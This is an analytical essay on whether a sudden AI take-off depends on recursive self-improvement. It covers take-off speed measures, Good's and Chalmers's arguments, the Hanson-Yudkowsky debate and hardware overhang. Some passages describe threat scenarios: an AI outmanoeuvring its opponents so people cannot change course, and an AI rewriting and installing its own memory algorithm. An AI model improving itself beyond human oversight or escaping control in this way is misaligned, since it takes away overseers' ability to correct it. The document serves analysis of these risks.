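# Whether a sudden AI take-off requires recursive self-improvement, and how automated research changes the labour behind AI progress

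## What sudden take-off and recursive self-improvement mean

An AI take-off is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Researchers have argued since the 1960s about how long it would last and what would drive it. Most accounts of a very short take-off rely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help make better AI systems, which then help make even better ones. Some researchers think AI could also advance suddenly without that loop, for instance if a new method made use of existing computer chips. The dispute is hard to settle partly because people use both "sudden take-off" and "recursive self-improvement" to mean several different things.

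The simplest measure of suddenness is clock time. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a take-off slow if it takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. Those cut-offs don't account for how quickly AI was improving beforehand. By a relative measure, a take-off is fast if progress that would have taken years at earlier rates takes months or less.

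Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) roughly estimate the earlier rates in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* by multiplying three trends. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and better methods cut the computation needed for a given result to about a third. Together, these give a roughly tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute", or a thousandfold increase over three years. Effective compute is an input to AI, and ability need not rise at the same rate, but the figure gives some sense of how much progress a fast take-off would fit into a few months.

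### A jump or a steep climb

Even with the pace fixed, "sudden" can mean either a discontinuity, which is a jump well above the earlier trend, or a very fast but smooth rise. Two invented curves show how much these differ.

Suppose an index of AI ability stands at 1 after doubling every year for a decade. On the first curve, it jumps from 1 to 16 in a single week and then stays at 16. This is a discontinuity, because four years of progress arrive in a week and the earlier trend did not predict it. Whether it is also a take-off depends on whether 16 is far beyond human ability. If it is, the take-off is over in a week. If reaching that level requires an index of about 1,000, the jump supplies only four of the ten doublings needed, and progress stops short of a take-off.

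The second curve also starts at 1, but each doubling takes half as long as the one before: 12 months, then 6, then 3. It reaches 32 after a little over 23 months and completes its tenth doubling, past 1,000, less than a day before the two years are up. The curve has no jumps, and an observer who spotted the rule after three doublings could have predicted the rest. But someone who extended the old trend of one doubling a year would have expected an index of 4 at the end of the second year, and would probably call what happened a discontinuity. So a claim that progress "broke the trend" means little unless it specifies the trend.

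Suppose ability, A, increases at a rate proportional to A raised to some power p. When p is 1, growth is exponential and the doubling time is constant. When p is below 1, growth is slower than exponential. When p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and A reaches infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. The second curve, which is invented, has p equal to 2.

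However, Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that faster-than-exponential growth need not have such an end date. If the rate of increase is proportional to A times the logarithm of A, growth eventually overtakes every exponential but never reaches infinity. The doubling times are roughly 12 months, 6, 4, 3, 2.4 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. Ten doublings then take about 35 months instead of just under 24. Anyone living through the early part of either curve would struggle to tell which one it was. Ord does not expect growth to actually reach infinity in either case, since some limit would presumably stop it first.

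The two invented curves also need different causes. A single event could produce the one-off jump, but doubling times that keep getting shorter need a continuing cause, and AI that speeds up AI research is the obvious candidate.

### Christiano's output test

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed the best-known test for distinguishing slow from fast take-offs in 2018. A take-off is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. Any other take-off is fast. World output grows by about 3 per cent a year, and doubling in four years takes about 19 per cent, so even a slow take-off would be the largest economic change in living memory. Christiano wanted the test to capture whether the world goes through a stage of very powerful AI before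 it has overwhelmingly powerful AI.

World economic growth has mostly met the test for a slow take-off, including during the Industrial Revolution. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* examined estimates of past world output and found two cases where output doubled without an earlier doubling that took four times as long. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, having never before doubled within four thousand years. It probably did something similar between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginnings of farming. The figures for those millennia are very sparse.

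But output measures what AI does in the economy, not what it can do. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* illustrates this by splitting the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that AI accounts for 1 unit of output in 100 and quadruples every year, while the other 99 units grow at 3 per cent a year. Total output goes from 100 to 106, 121, 172 and then 367. It more than doubles in the fourth year, after rising by less than 80 per cent over the four years before that. By Christiano's test this is a fast take-off, yet the AI part grew at the same rate throughout. Its growth barely showed in the total at first because AI was such a small part of the economy.

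Center on Long-Term Risk's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* describes two scenarios in which the test's result does not match the events that matter. In the first, new inventions take years to spread through the economy. AI research accelerates in plain view and alarms many people, but because the robots arrive late, output growth jumps from 3 per cent to 300 per cent without passing through 30. The test classifies this take-off as fast, even though the world had plenty of warning. In the second, a government and a company pool their computing centres and build a human-level system that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The system outmanoeuvres its opponents, and people lose the ability to change course. Because it is so expensive, though, it moves the economy only gradually. Output doubles over four years before it doubles over one, so the test classifies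 this take-off as slow.

Christiano had described the fast scenario as growth leaping from 3 per cent to 3,000 per cent a year. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), an annotated exchange about the 2018 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued for an abrupt take-off, objected more bluntly that no such year would occur. He said growth would stay near its usual rate until AI abruptly ended human civilisation. Output statistics would then show nothing unusual beforehand, and Christiano's test would fit this case only if it counted the machines' later conversion of the solar system as output. Read literally, the test also classes a century of ordinary growth as "fast", because if world output never doubles within a year, no four-year doubling comes before a one-year doubling.

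Calling a smooth take-off "slow" has caused confusion. It can reach a given level of AI sooner than an abrupt one, because AI starts helping with AI development earlier. The LessWrong writer Raemon, in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, weakly expects this to be the usual case and proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead. Christiano's test is still useful as a question about the economy that forecasters can bet on, but it does not show whether AI ability jumped.

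### Three meanings of recursive self-improvement

In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), the economist Tom Cunningham collected widely varying definitions of recursive self-improvement and related terms, beginning with one from the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. In 2007 Yudkowsky described a "seed AI", a program designed to understand and modify itself. In 2014 Bostrom described an early system designing an improved version of itself, a process that might continue long enough to produce an "intelligence explosion". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, distinguished a "maximalist" meaning, a system smart enough to design its own successor autonomously, from a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI laboratories.

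Parker Whitfill and Cunningham then sorted current uses of the term into three groups, in a note for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. They found that all three groups mean some feedback in which the abilities of AI models help to improve AI models. The first group, which includes Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, counts any such feedback. The second counts only feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. The third requires full autonomy, meaning that AI does the whole job without people.

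Under the first meaning, recursive self-improvement is already happening. Genewein and colleagues count software that searches for better neural-network designs and AI that helps to lay out chips as weak loops. People have always used tools to make better tools, so this meaning would cover almost any technology since the dawn of humanity, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

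For the second meaning, Cunningham and colleagues prefer the term "self-sustaining acceleration": AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers and the stock of chips stay fixed. In September 2026 they roughly calculated that the feedback was rising but still too weak for this. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) sets a related condition, based on work instead of time. Each system in the chain must help build a successor that is better at improving AI, meaning that it needs less work for a similar gain or gets a bigger gain from the same resources. The first condition can hold without the second. If each improvement takes twice the work of the last but four times as many AI researchers are available to do it, improvements arrive faster even though each one takes more work.

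In the third meaning, which Marina Favaro and Clark adopted for Anthropic in June 2026, an AI system can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously. They added that AI had not reached that point. A month earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had reported on Anthropic's research agenda and used the same term for something much weaker: AI that contributes to speeding up AI research. The company saw early signs of this. Someone who read both could have drawn opposite conclusions about whether recursive self-improvement had begun.

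The three meanings are distinct, and full autonomy is not simply the most advanced of them. Autonomy concerns who does the work, while acceleration concerns how fast it goes. Progress could slow every year in a laboratory with no human researchers if new ideas became hard enough to find. It could also speed up every year while people still chose every experiment, if AI did the rest quickly enough. None of this has to happen inside a single program. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes improvement that runs through a whole research organisation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers, and warns that greater AI participation alone does not demonstrate a sustained loop.

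Whether a sudden take-off requires recursive self-improvement depends on what the term means. If any feedback counts, a take-off starting from today's laboratories would certainly include some, because AI already helps with the research. That is nearly trivial, and it leaves open whether the feedback caused the suddenness. If the term means feedback strong enough to accelerate progress, a one-off jump does not require it, but ever-shorter doublings do if the number of researchers and the stock of chips stay fixed. If the stock of chips can grow, there is another route, which Cunningham and colleagues also model, in which better AI brings in more money, the money buys more computation for training, and the extra computation yields better AI without any improvement in methods. If the term means full autonomy, neither kind of take-off requires it.

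### The inputs, and how far one can replace another

How much a feedback loop can achieve depends on the inputs to AI progress. Research labour is the thinking and coding used to improve AI, whether people or AI systems do it. Experiment compute is the computation researchers use to test ideas. Training compute is the computation used to train the models a company releases, and data is the material those models learn from. Once AI systems do research, inference compute becomes another input, because every running copy of an AI researcher uses chips.

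In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, these inputs act in two stages. Labour, experiments and inference first produce better methods, which raise algorithmic efficiency, the amount of ability a developer gets from a given amount of computation. Efficiency then combines with training compute and data to produce a more capable model. Efficiency has risen so much that, by one simple measure, the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. The same paper cites an estimate that experiments used 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10 per cent.

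Automating research mostly adds labour, so its effect on AI progress depends heavily on whether labour can replace other inputs, such as computation. Two inputs are substitutes when more of one makes up for less of the other, and complements when each is of little use without the other. Suppose a research project takes 100 hours of thinking and 100 hours of waiting for experiments to run. AI that thinks ten times as fast cuts the total from 200 hours to 110, and even instant thinking could not bring it below 100. Here thinking and experiments are complements, and the experiments have become the bottleneck. If the AI can also work out in advance which experiments are not worth running, so that only 20 hours of them are needed, the project takes 30 hours because labour has partly replaced computation.

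Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is above 1, plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but when it is below 1, the scarcer input increasingly limits progress. Nobody has a firm value for AI research. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate it from changes in the relative price of researchers and computation, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the findings as inconclusive.

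### Necessary, sufficient, both or neither

One question about recursive self-improvement is whether a sudden take-off could happen without it. Genewein and colleagues list four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: more computing power, a new kind of AI, large collectives of AI agents, and recursive improvement. On this list, AI could reach superintelligence without recursive improvement, but anyone who claims that it could do so suddenly still has to show that one of the other routes could be quick.

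The other question is whether self-improvement is sufficient for a sudden take-off. In 1965, Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" result. The answer can depend on how self-improvement is defined. Ord uses the term for everything from AI giving slight help to AI doing all the work, and includes loops whose gains soon fade, so self-improvement in his sense cannot be sufficient. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, requires a closed loop in which each new model brings bigger improvements than the last and friction never builds up. Progress in such a loop speeds up by definition, so the question is then whether a real laboratory could meet those conditions. Lambert doubts it, and expects friction to make progress look closer to linear than exponential.

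Whether recursive self-improvement is necessary for a sudden take-off is also independent of whether it is sufficient. It would be neither if putting idle chips to use could cause a sudden jump in capabilities, while every self-improvement loop died out. Self-improvement might instead be the only possible cause of a sudden take-off but usually fail to produce one, which would make it necessary but not sufficient.

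## Whether self-improvement is enough to make take-off sudden

The argument that self-improvement would be sufficient goes back to I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can. After that, ultraintelligent machines would design all later ones, on principles that Good did not try to guess. Good thought it more probable than not that people would build the first one within the twentieth century. As Ord notes, the argument relies on repeating the design step. Written out in full, it has four premises:

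1. People can build a machine that surpasses them at all intellectual work.
2. Designing such machines is intellectual work.
3. Each machine can design one better than itself.
4. The gains do not shrink too fast from one machine to the next.

The first premise is stronger than it needs to be. In *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of Good's argument, Chalmers (2010) showed that one "self-amplifying" ability could keep the loop going. An ability is self-amplifying if increasing it makes a system proportionately better at building systems with that ability. Programming might be an example. But runaway growth in programming ability would amount to an AI take-off only if other abilities, such as scientific reasoning, rose with it. Chalmers suspected that enough of them would, but called the strength of the link between them an open question.

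One objection to the first premise is that human intelligence may already be close to the maximum. Chalmers replied that it would be surprising if evolution had recently come near an upper limit.

### The proportionality thesis

The last two premises depend on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people score 100 on some scale of intelligence and the best machine they can build scores 110. That machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designers, so by the thesis it can build something at least 10 per cent better than they could, which means a score of 121 or more. At that rate, machines reach a hundred times the human level in 49 generations. The thesis only has to hold for one kind of machine, and only for those 49 generations.

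Chalmers also described how self-improvement could fail to produce a take-off. The gains might halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on. The machines would then never get more than about 21 per cent above the human level.

Gains could also shrink more slowly, to a half, a third and then a quarter of the original 10 per cent. There is then no ceiling, and each machine designs a better one. But it takes about 620 generations to reach twice the human level, and about 60 billion billion to reach 100 times the human level. So the third premise could always hold without producing a sudden take-off.

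The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that if gains shrink exponentially, their total approaches a limit. Chalmers later replied that the formal argument sets a minimum size for every gain. This answers the logical objection, but it is still disputed whether each machine can deliver a gain at least that large.

Chalmers gave two main reasons for expecting large gains. The first is that small differences between designers can lead to very large differences in what they design. Alan Turing helped to create the computer, for example, while an average person would have created nothing comparable. The second is that designers can leap to a promising design that is quite different from the current one, instead of improving the current one in small steps. The Turing example is weaker than it looks, because the thesis requires the designed system to be good at designing. An invention can be hugely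 valuable without that, and the early computer was not a better computer designer than Turing.

A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences came up with a parody of Good's argument. It imagines a superteacher, someone who teaches better than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone expects that. A teacher who is 10 per cent better does not reliably produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better, and the capacity of the human brain probably limits the gains. AI design may well be different, but the two arguments have the same form, so the form alone cannot establish Good's conclusion.

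Chalmers had no decisive argument for the proportionality thesis, though he thought the prospects for an intelligence explosion might depend largely on it. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that the growth assumptions are scientifically implausible and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom overcomes the case for scepticism.

None of the four premises is about time, either. If each round took decades, the loop could satisfy all four and still take centuries. Chalmers's time limits were loose enough to allow a slow take-off. He allowed centuries for human-level AI, then "decades" for each of two further steps, first to AI beyond the most intelligent human and then to superintelligence.

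To get suddenness, Chalmers added a separate idea, the "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had set out in 1985. If AI systems doing research need two years of their own thinking time to double the speed of computers, and then run on the faster computers, each doubling takes half as long as the last, as in the second invented curve earlier, until physical limits intervene. A speed explosion and an intelligence explosion can each happen without the other, because AI could get faster without getting cleverer, or get cleverer through rounds of improvement that each take a decade.

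### Bostrom's formula and the crossover

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expressed the speed of a take-off, meaning the rate at which a system's intelligence improves, as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how much effort each gain takes. Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point at which the system itself starts to supply most of the optimisation power.

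*Superintelligence 6*, an online guide to that part of the book, reconstructs the argument as follows. After the crossover, optimisation power grows faster and faster, because it rises with the AI's ability. Recalcitrance does not grow much before AI reaches superintelligence. AI therefore goes from the crossover to superintelligence within minutes to years.

Progress doesn't have to speed up suddenly at the crossover, when the AI becomes the main contributor. Suppose outside researchers always supply 10 units of effort, and the AI supplies as many units as its ability score. As ability rises from 9 to 10 to 11, total effort rises from 19 to 20 to 21, so progress is only slightly faster after the crossover than before it.

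What happens later depends on recalcitrance. The table assumes that the AI now does nearly all the work and that its effort stays proportional to its ability.

| When ability doubles, recalcitrance... | The next doubling of ability takes... |
|---|---|
| quadruples | four times as long as the last |
| doubles | twice as long as the last |
| stays the same | as long as the last |
| halves | half as long as the last |

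All four cases involve an AI that improves itself and does nearly all the work, but the doublings get shorter only in the last one. Constant recalcitrance produces steady exponential growth, which could be fast or slow depending on how high the recalcitrance is. Bostrom's argument therefore depends on his claim about recalcitrance, just as Chalmers's depends on the proportionality thesis. Bostrom gave reasons to think recalcitrance might be low, but the formula is compatible with every row of the table.

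The crossover may also be harder to reach than it sounds. An AI project relies on chip designers, software suppliers and researchers elsewhere who publish their methods. Its own AI has to contribute more than all of them combined.

### Tools that improve tools

The economist Robin Hanson made this dependence on other people central to his 2008 case against Yudkowsky. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the essays from both sides. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for very rapid, runaway self-improvement.

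Hanson judged self-improving AI by the long record of tools that help make better tools. He imagined a company, UberTool, that develops a set of tools that improve one another, keeps the main improvements to itself, and plans to emerge so productive that it can dominate most industries. Hanson wrote that bursts of mutual improvement happen but usually run out quickly, and that at most three in history have had a large and lasting effect on world economic growth.

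The closest real example Hanson knew of was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools, and then led a team that tried to do it. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals a mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. Yet these tools did not seem to make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools themselves. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

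Engelbart's project is good evidence that a self-improvement loop can be real but weak. It is weaker evidence on whether AI progress as a whole could be sudden, because many parties can improve quickly together. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises Hanson as expecting a gradual revolution in which each invention leads to others over decades or centuries. But in a 2008 article that Cunningham quotes, Hanson wrote that a technological singularity could soon cut the doubling time of the world economy from about 15 years to between a week and a month. That would be an extremely fast take-off, even if no single project pulled far ahead of the others.

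Yudkowsky thought one project probably would pull far ahead of the others. In 2008, AI programs had such different designs that an improvement to one was hard to transfer to another. Even two copies of the same program would store what they learned about apples in different forms if they learned it separately. Improvements would therefore tend to stay inside the system that made them. This argument is weaker now because most leading models use versions of the same basic design, the transformer, and developers can often copy one another's methods.

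### Why Yudkowsky expected a fizzle or an explosion

Yudkowsky replied to the Engelbart example that better tools had left the team's brains unchanged, whereas an AI could also improve itself. For example, an AI could be given what looks like an ordinary programming task, writing a better version of the algorithm it uses to store memories. It could then install the result in itself and start the next task with a better memory.

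In "Recursive Self-Improvement", Yudkowsky compared this to reinvesting the interest on a bond. Someone who receives $10 a year and spends it has received $30 after three years, but someone who buys more bonds with each payment also earns interest on the interest, so the total grows exponentially. The equation changes from y = mt to dy/dt = my.

Yudkowsky then applied the idea to history. Brains improved at a steady or slightly accelerating rate while natural selection worked in roughly the same way throughout. Knowledge and technology then grew exponentially, or somewhat faster, with human brains staying roughly the same. With AI, technology would start to redesign the minds that produce it, and he saw no reason for the old growth rates to continue after that.

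In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky said that most AIs would not take off and that a loop of self-improvement could stay stuck "for a billion years". For example, a compiler, which translates code into a form that a computer can run, may also make programs faster. If it processes its own code, it might run 50 per cent faster, but it would still apply only the same optimisations, so a second pass would gain nothing. EURISKO, an early AI program that could modify its own rules of thumb, made some useful changes to itself and then stalled. A reply in the same exchange pointed out that his view leaves open which kinds of AI would accelerate.

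Yudkowsky made the stronger claim that a self-improving AI would almost certainly either stop improving or improve explosively. He argued that a gentle take-off would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns, and based this partly on a comparison of human and chimpanzee brains. He also thought that spare hardware could turn slow self-improvement into fast self-improvement.

Readers of *Hard Takeoff*, the essay that followed, objected to Yudkowsky's keyhole argument. One noted that the growth rate m in dy/dt = my can take any value, so the equation has no dividing line between fast and slow. Another asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a six-month take-off when he had also written that no mathematics would predict the course of a take-off. Yudkowsky replied that one can estimate the size of the keyhole an asteroid must pass through to hit Earth without knowing exactly where the asteroid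 will go. He argued that the speeds people find natural are a tiny part of the possible range.

The asteroid comparison works only if there is reason to think the possible speeds are widely spread. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's likely paths from observations, but nobody had a similar calculation for self-improving AI. Progress could also miss the keyhole without flatlining or exploding. In the second row of the table above, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so progress slows without stopping. Another commenter noted that AI would be tied to human speeds at the start, because people would do the early work of improving it, possibly for many years.

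### A mediocre version first

Christiano's 2018 essay developed that last point into probably the best-known argument for a gradual build-up. Before there is AI that is very good at improving AI, there will be AI that is mediocre at it, because many people are trying to build useful AI and will normally build and use a slightly worse version first. AI research would then speed up gradually as each version contributed more to building the next.

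This objection applies only to a discontinuity. Christiano still expected progress to be extremely fast by the time AI reached human level. He disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about how much would have changed before then.

Yudkowsky had already offered a reason why a smooth build-up might still lead to a sudden take-off. In a nuclear chain reaction, each neutron causes the release of others. If each leads to an average of 0.9994 more, the reaction dies out, but if the average is 1.0006, it keeps growing. A small, smooth increase in that average can therefore change the outcome completely. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* clarifies that the comparison is with a pile of nuclear fuel going from almost inert to highly reactive at a critical mass, not with the increase in explosive power from TNT to nuclear bombs.

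To put rough numbers on the analogy for AI, suppose each improvement to AI enables it to find k further improvements of the same size. When k is below 1, each improvement people make eventually leads to 1/(1 − k) improvements, counting the original. The total is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9, and 100 when k is 0.99. So a loop too weak to sustain itself can still greatly multiply human effort. If k rose slowly enough, people would see Christiano's mediocre AI while k was still below 1. If k went from 0.5 to above 1 in a week, they would have almost no warning.

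Crossing the critical level doesn't guarantee speed either. With k at 1.0006, the number of new improvements per generation takes about 1,156 generations to double. Neutron generations are very short, but if a generation of AI improvements took a month, the doubling would take 96 years. For take-off to be sudden, the loop would have to go well past the critical level or have very short generations.

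Yudkowsky's 2008 position also left some room for a smooth approach, since he allowed in a further essay that programmers might steadily raise an AI to average human ability while it contributed little to its own improvement. He thought this less likely than an AI that improved itself from a lower level, and said it would count against him to some degree. Progress up to 2026 has been closer to the smooth case. AI helps with AI research, but people have driven most of the improvement. Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation in September 2026 still put the feedback below the level needed for self-sustaining acceleration. This pattern also fits Christiano's expectation that weaker loops come first. It is not strong evidence about what happens next, because Yudkowsky did not expect the smooth stage to continue far beyond human level.

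Yudkowsky's 2013 technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* calls the missing quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional thinking ability an AI gets by putting its existing ability into better algorithms, faster computers or more computing power. Good's premises require these returns to be positive and not to fall too quickly, but give no reason why this must be so. If returns fall sharply, self-improvement stalls, as it did in EURISKO. If they hold up, progress can accelerate smoothly for years, and if they are strong enough, it can run away. Even then, Ord shows that growth cannot approach infinity at a definite date unless the time each round of improvement takes rapidly approaches zero. Self-improvement alone is therefore not enough for a sudden take-off, though it could be with high enough returns and short enough rounds.

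## Jumps from spare computing power

A hardware overhang could let AI jump ahead without improving itself. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines this as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone develops the software for them. If the software instead comes while the hardware is still expensive, the first powerful AI will be rare.

### How an overhang builds up

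In this argument, chips get cheaper and more plentiful for years, whether or not anyone knows how to build human-level AI. Then someone finds the missing method. Because the chips are already there, developers can immediately run many copies of the new system, run it faster or train a larger version.

Suppose, for illustration, that the hardware a project can afford doubles every two years. If the method arrives just as the project can afford to run one copy, the project has to wait two years to run a second. If the method arrives 20 years later, the project can run 1,024 copies on the first day.

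*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examined the claim that cheap, human-level processing power would lead to human-level AI within about two decades. Sandberg summarised the paper's conclusion in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If hardware is the bottleneck, researchers will build the first human-level system as soon as they can barely afford it. Few chips will be left to run extra copies, and AI will at first improve only as fast as hardware does. If software is the bottleneck, human-level AI will arrive later, when there is far more hardware than one copy needs, and the take-off could be very sharp. Sandberg therefore found it hard to make a coherent case for a late, smooth take-off.

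Sandberg suspected that software was the real limit. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science about twentyfold, but AI had not improved as radically. He also thought that 10,000 researchers working for one year probably could not match 1,000 working for ten, because some insights and experiments have to come one after another.

Bostrom's version emphasises buying hardware more. As *Superintelligence 6* summarises it, a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by purchasing more chips. If the extra demand pushed up prices, the world's stock of chips might grow quickly too.

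Extra chips can be used to run more copies of an AI, speed up each copy or run a larger model, but the gains differ. Doubling the chips allows about twice as many copies, but it does not usually double the speed of one copy, partly because data takes time to move between chips. The gains from size are harder to predict. AI Impacts gives a hypothetical case in which each doubling of hardware adds 20 IQ points. An AI 20 points above the smartest human might be able to solve problems that thousands of scientists have failed to solve.

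### Copies, purchases and lifted limits

*Taboo compute overhang* points out that researchers use the term "compute overhang" in several ways, and recommends defining it every time. Three of these meanings describe situations that could each cause a jump, for different reasons.

One possible source of a jump is that running a finished model takes much less computing power than training it. When training ends, the developer can use the same chips to run many copies. A comment on AI Impacts' blog notes that a single training run could therefore take the world from a state where nobody has some capability to one where anyone with the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run many copies.

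An overhang can also mean that a developer could suddenly buy much more hardware. *Taboo compute overhang* tentatively prefers this meaning, and measures the overhang by how far developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs. Money alone may not be enough to scale up quickly. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* expects investors to spend in steps and check the returns before spending more. It also expects larger projects to take longer from first plans to product.

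The remaining possibility is that someone lifts a limit on the use of computing power. Suppose governments ban larger training runs for three years and then end the ban. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimated, the same budget buys about 3.4 times as much when the ban ends as when it began. Developers could then make several years' worth of progress quickly.

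In a 2023 essay for AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger looked for similar surges in other technologies and found no clear examples. A reader replied on AI Impacts' blog that AI might be different, because its bottleneck might be computing power, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. That seems right as long as chipmakers keep investing, but a ban would probably reduce the demand that pays for better chips. A surge that only returned AI to its old trend would be fast but not a discontinuity.

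### How many copies the training hardware could run

The number of copies depends only on how much computation training uses per hour and how much one copy uses per hour of running. In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a model with 1 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) for 100 days on 20 trillion tokens (short pieces of text).

Running a model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Training takes about three times as many, because the computer also has to work out how to adjust the parameters. The calculation then goes as follows:

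1. Training takes 6 × 1 trillion × 20 trillion operations, or 1.2 × 10²⁶. Spread over 2,400 hours, that is 5 × 10²² an hour.
2. A copy that processes 50 tokens a second gets through 180,000 an hour. At 2 trillion operations each, it needs 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations an hour.
3. Dividing the first hourly figure by the second gives about 140,000 copies.

This assumes that the chips run the model as efficiently as they trained it. At only a fifth of that efficiency, they could run about 28,000 copies.

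If a developer trains a model on D tokens for N seconds and each copy processes s tokens a second, the training hardware can run 3D/(Ns) copies. The number of parameters cancels out, but developers usually train larger models on more data, so the training hardware for a larger model tends to be able to run more copies of it. Lukas Finnveden's *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (2023) assumes 20 tokens of training data per parameter. A model ten times as large then takes a hundred times as much computation to train but only ten times as much to run. If training takes equally long, its training hardware can run ten times as many copies.

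Finnveden also estimated that if developers trained a model for a year on a quarter of the AI chips that existed in 2023, the same chips could then process about 23 million tokens a second. That is enough to run roughly 500,000 copies of the model at 50 tokens a second each.

Those copies might not be good enough to replace experts, though. Some newer models do better on hard problems when they use much more computation per task, so the first AI to match top experts might be very expensive to run. Ryan Greenblatt estimated the effect in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*. He started from OpenAI's spending of about $5 billion a year on computing, or $570,000 an hour. If that tripled every year for three years, it would reach about $15 million an hour. A human expert costs perhaps $300 an hour, and Greenblatt supposed that the AI would cost ten times as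 much, or $3,000 an hour. At that rate, $15 million an hour would pay for 5,000 AI experts at once. They can work about four times as many hours as people do, so they would amount to about 20,000 human experts.

Earlier estimates had suggested tens or hundreds of millions. Greenblatt did not expect the shortage to last, and thought three months or less was plausible, because running costs fall quickly and AI would be speeding up the research that lowers them. But AI labour would then increase steeply over months instead of jumping on the day training ended, and part of the increase would depend on AI improving AI.

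### Would a slightly worse system get there first?

Spare chips do not cause a jump by themselves. If a new system can make good use of them, a slightly worse system could probably have used them slightly earlier.

Suppose there are enough spare chips to run 1,000 copies of an AI system, and better methods raise each copy's output from 10 per cent of a person's work to 20, 40 and then 80 per cent in successive years. The copies' total output rises from the work of 100 people to that of 200, 400 and 800. The spare chips make each total larger, but output still only doubles each year.

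The same problem affects the example of running copies after training. When training ends and the developer can run 140,000 copies of the new model, it is already running many copies of the previous one. The jump is therefore only the difference between what the two models can do. If the new model is slightly better, the jump is small, however many copies there are.

Finnveden expected a great deal of mediocre AI thinking before AI matched human experts, which is close to Christiano's argument that a mediocre version comes first. With so many copies available, AI could contribute more to AI research than people do even while each token was worth less than a second of a researcher's thought.

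The objection fails if the missing piece is all-or-nothing. In the example with 1,000 copies, suppose each copy is useless until the method is complete, and can then do 80 per cent of a person's work. The total goes from nothing to the work of 800 people at once, and no slightly worse system could have used the chips earlier. In such cases the missing piece causes the jump, and the number of spare chips determines its size. Finnveden allows for something like this in a footnote, which says that if extra numbers and speed can't make up for a lack of intelligence, people might do most AI research until AI finally "gets it" and overtakes them by a huge margin.

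This disagreement has influenced views on how quickly to develop AI. Some people argued that developers should advance as fast as possible, so that the best systems would always need most of the world's hardware and little would sit unused. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, an online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects this argument. It adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the argument in 2023 and then rushed to build far more computing hardware.

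The supplement replies that intelligence probably has thresholds. It describes an AI that needs a large share of the world's computing power, then discovers algorithms and chip designs that allow a thousand smarter and much faster AIs. That jump could certainly be sudden, but it comes from AI improving AI, so the example does not show that spare chips would be enough for a sudden jump without self-improvement.

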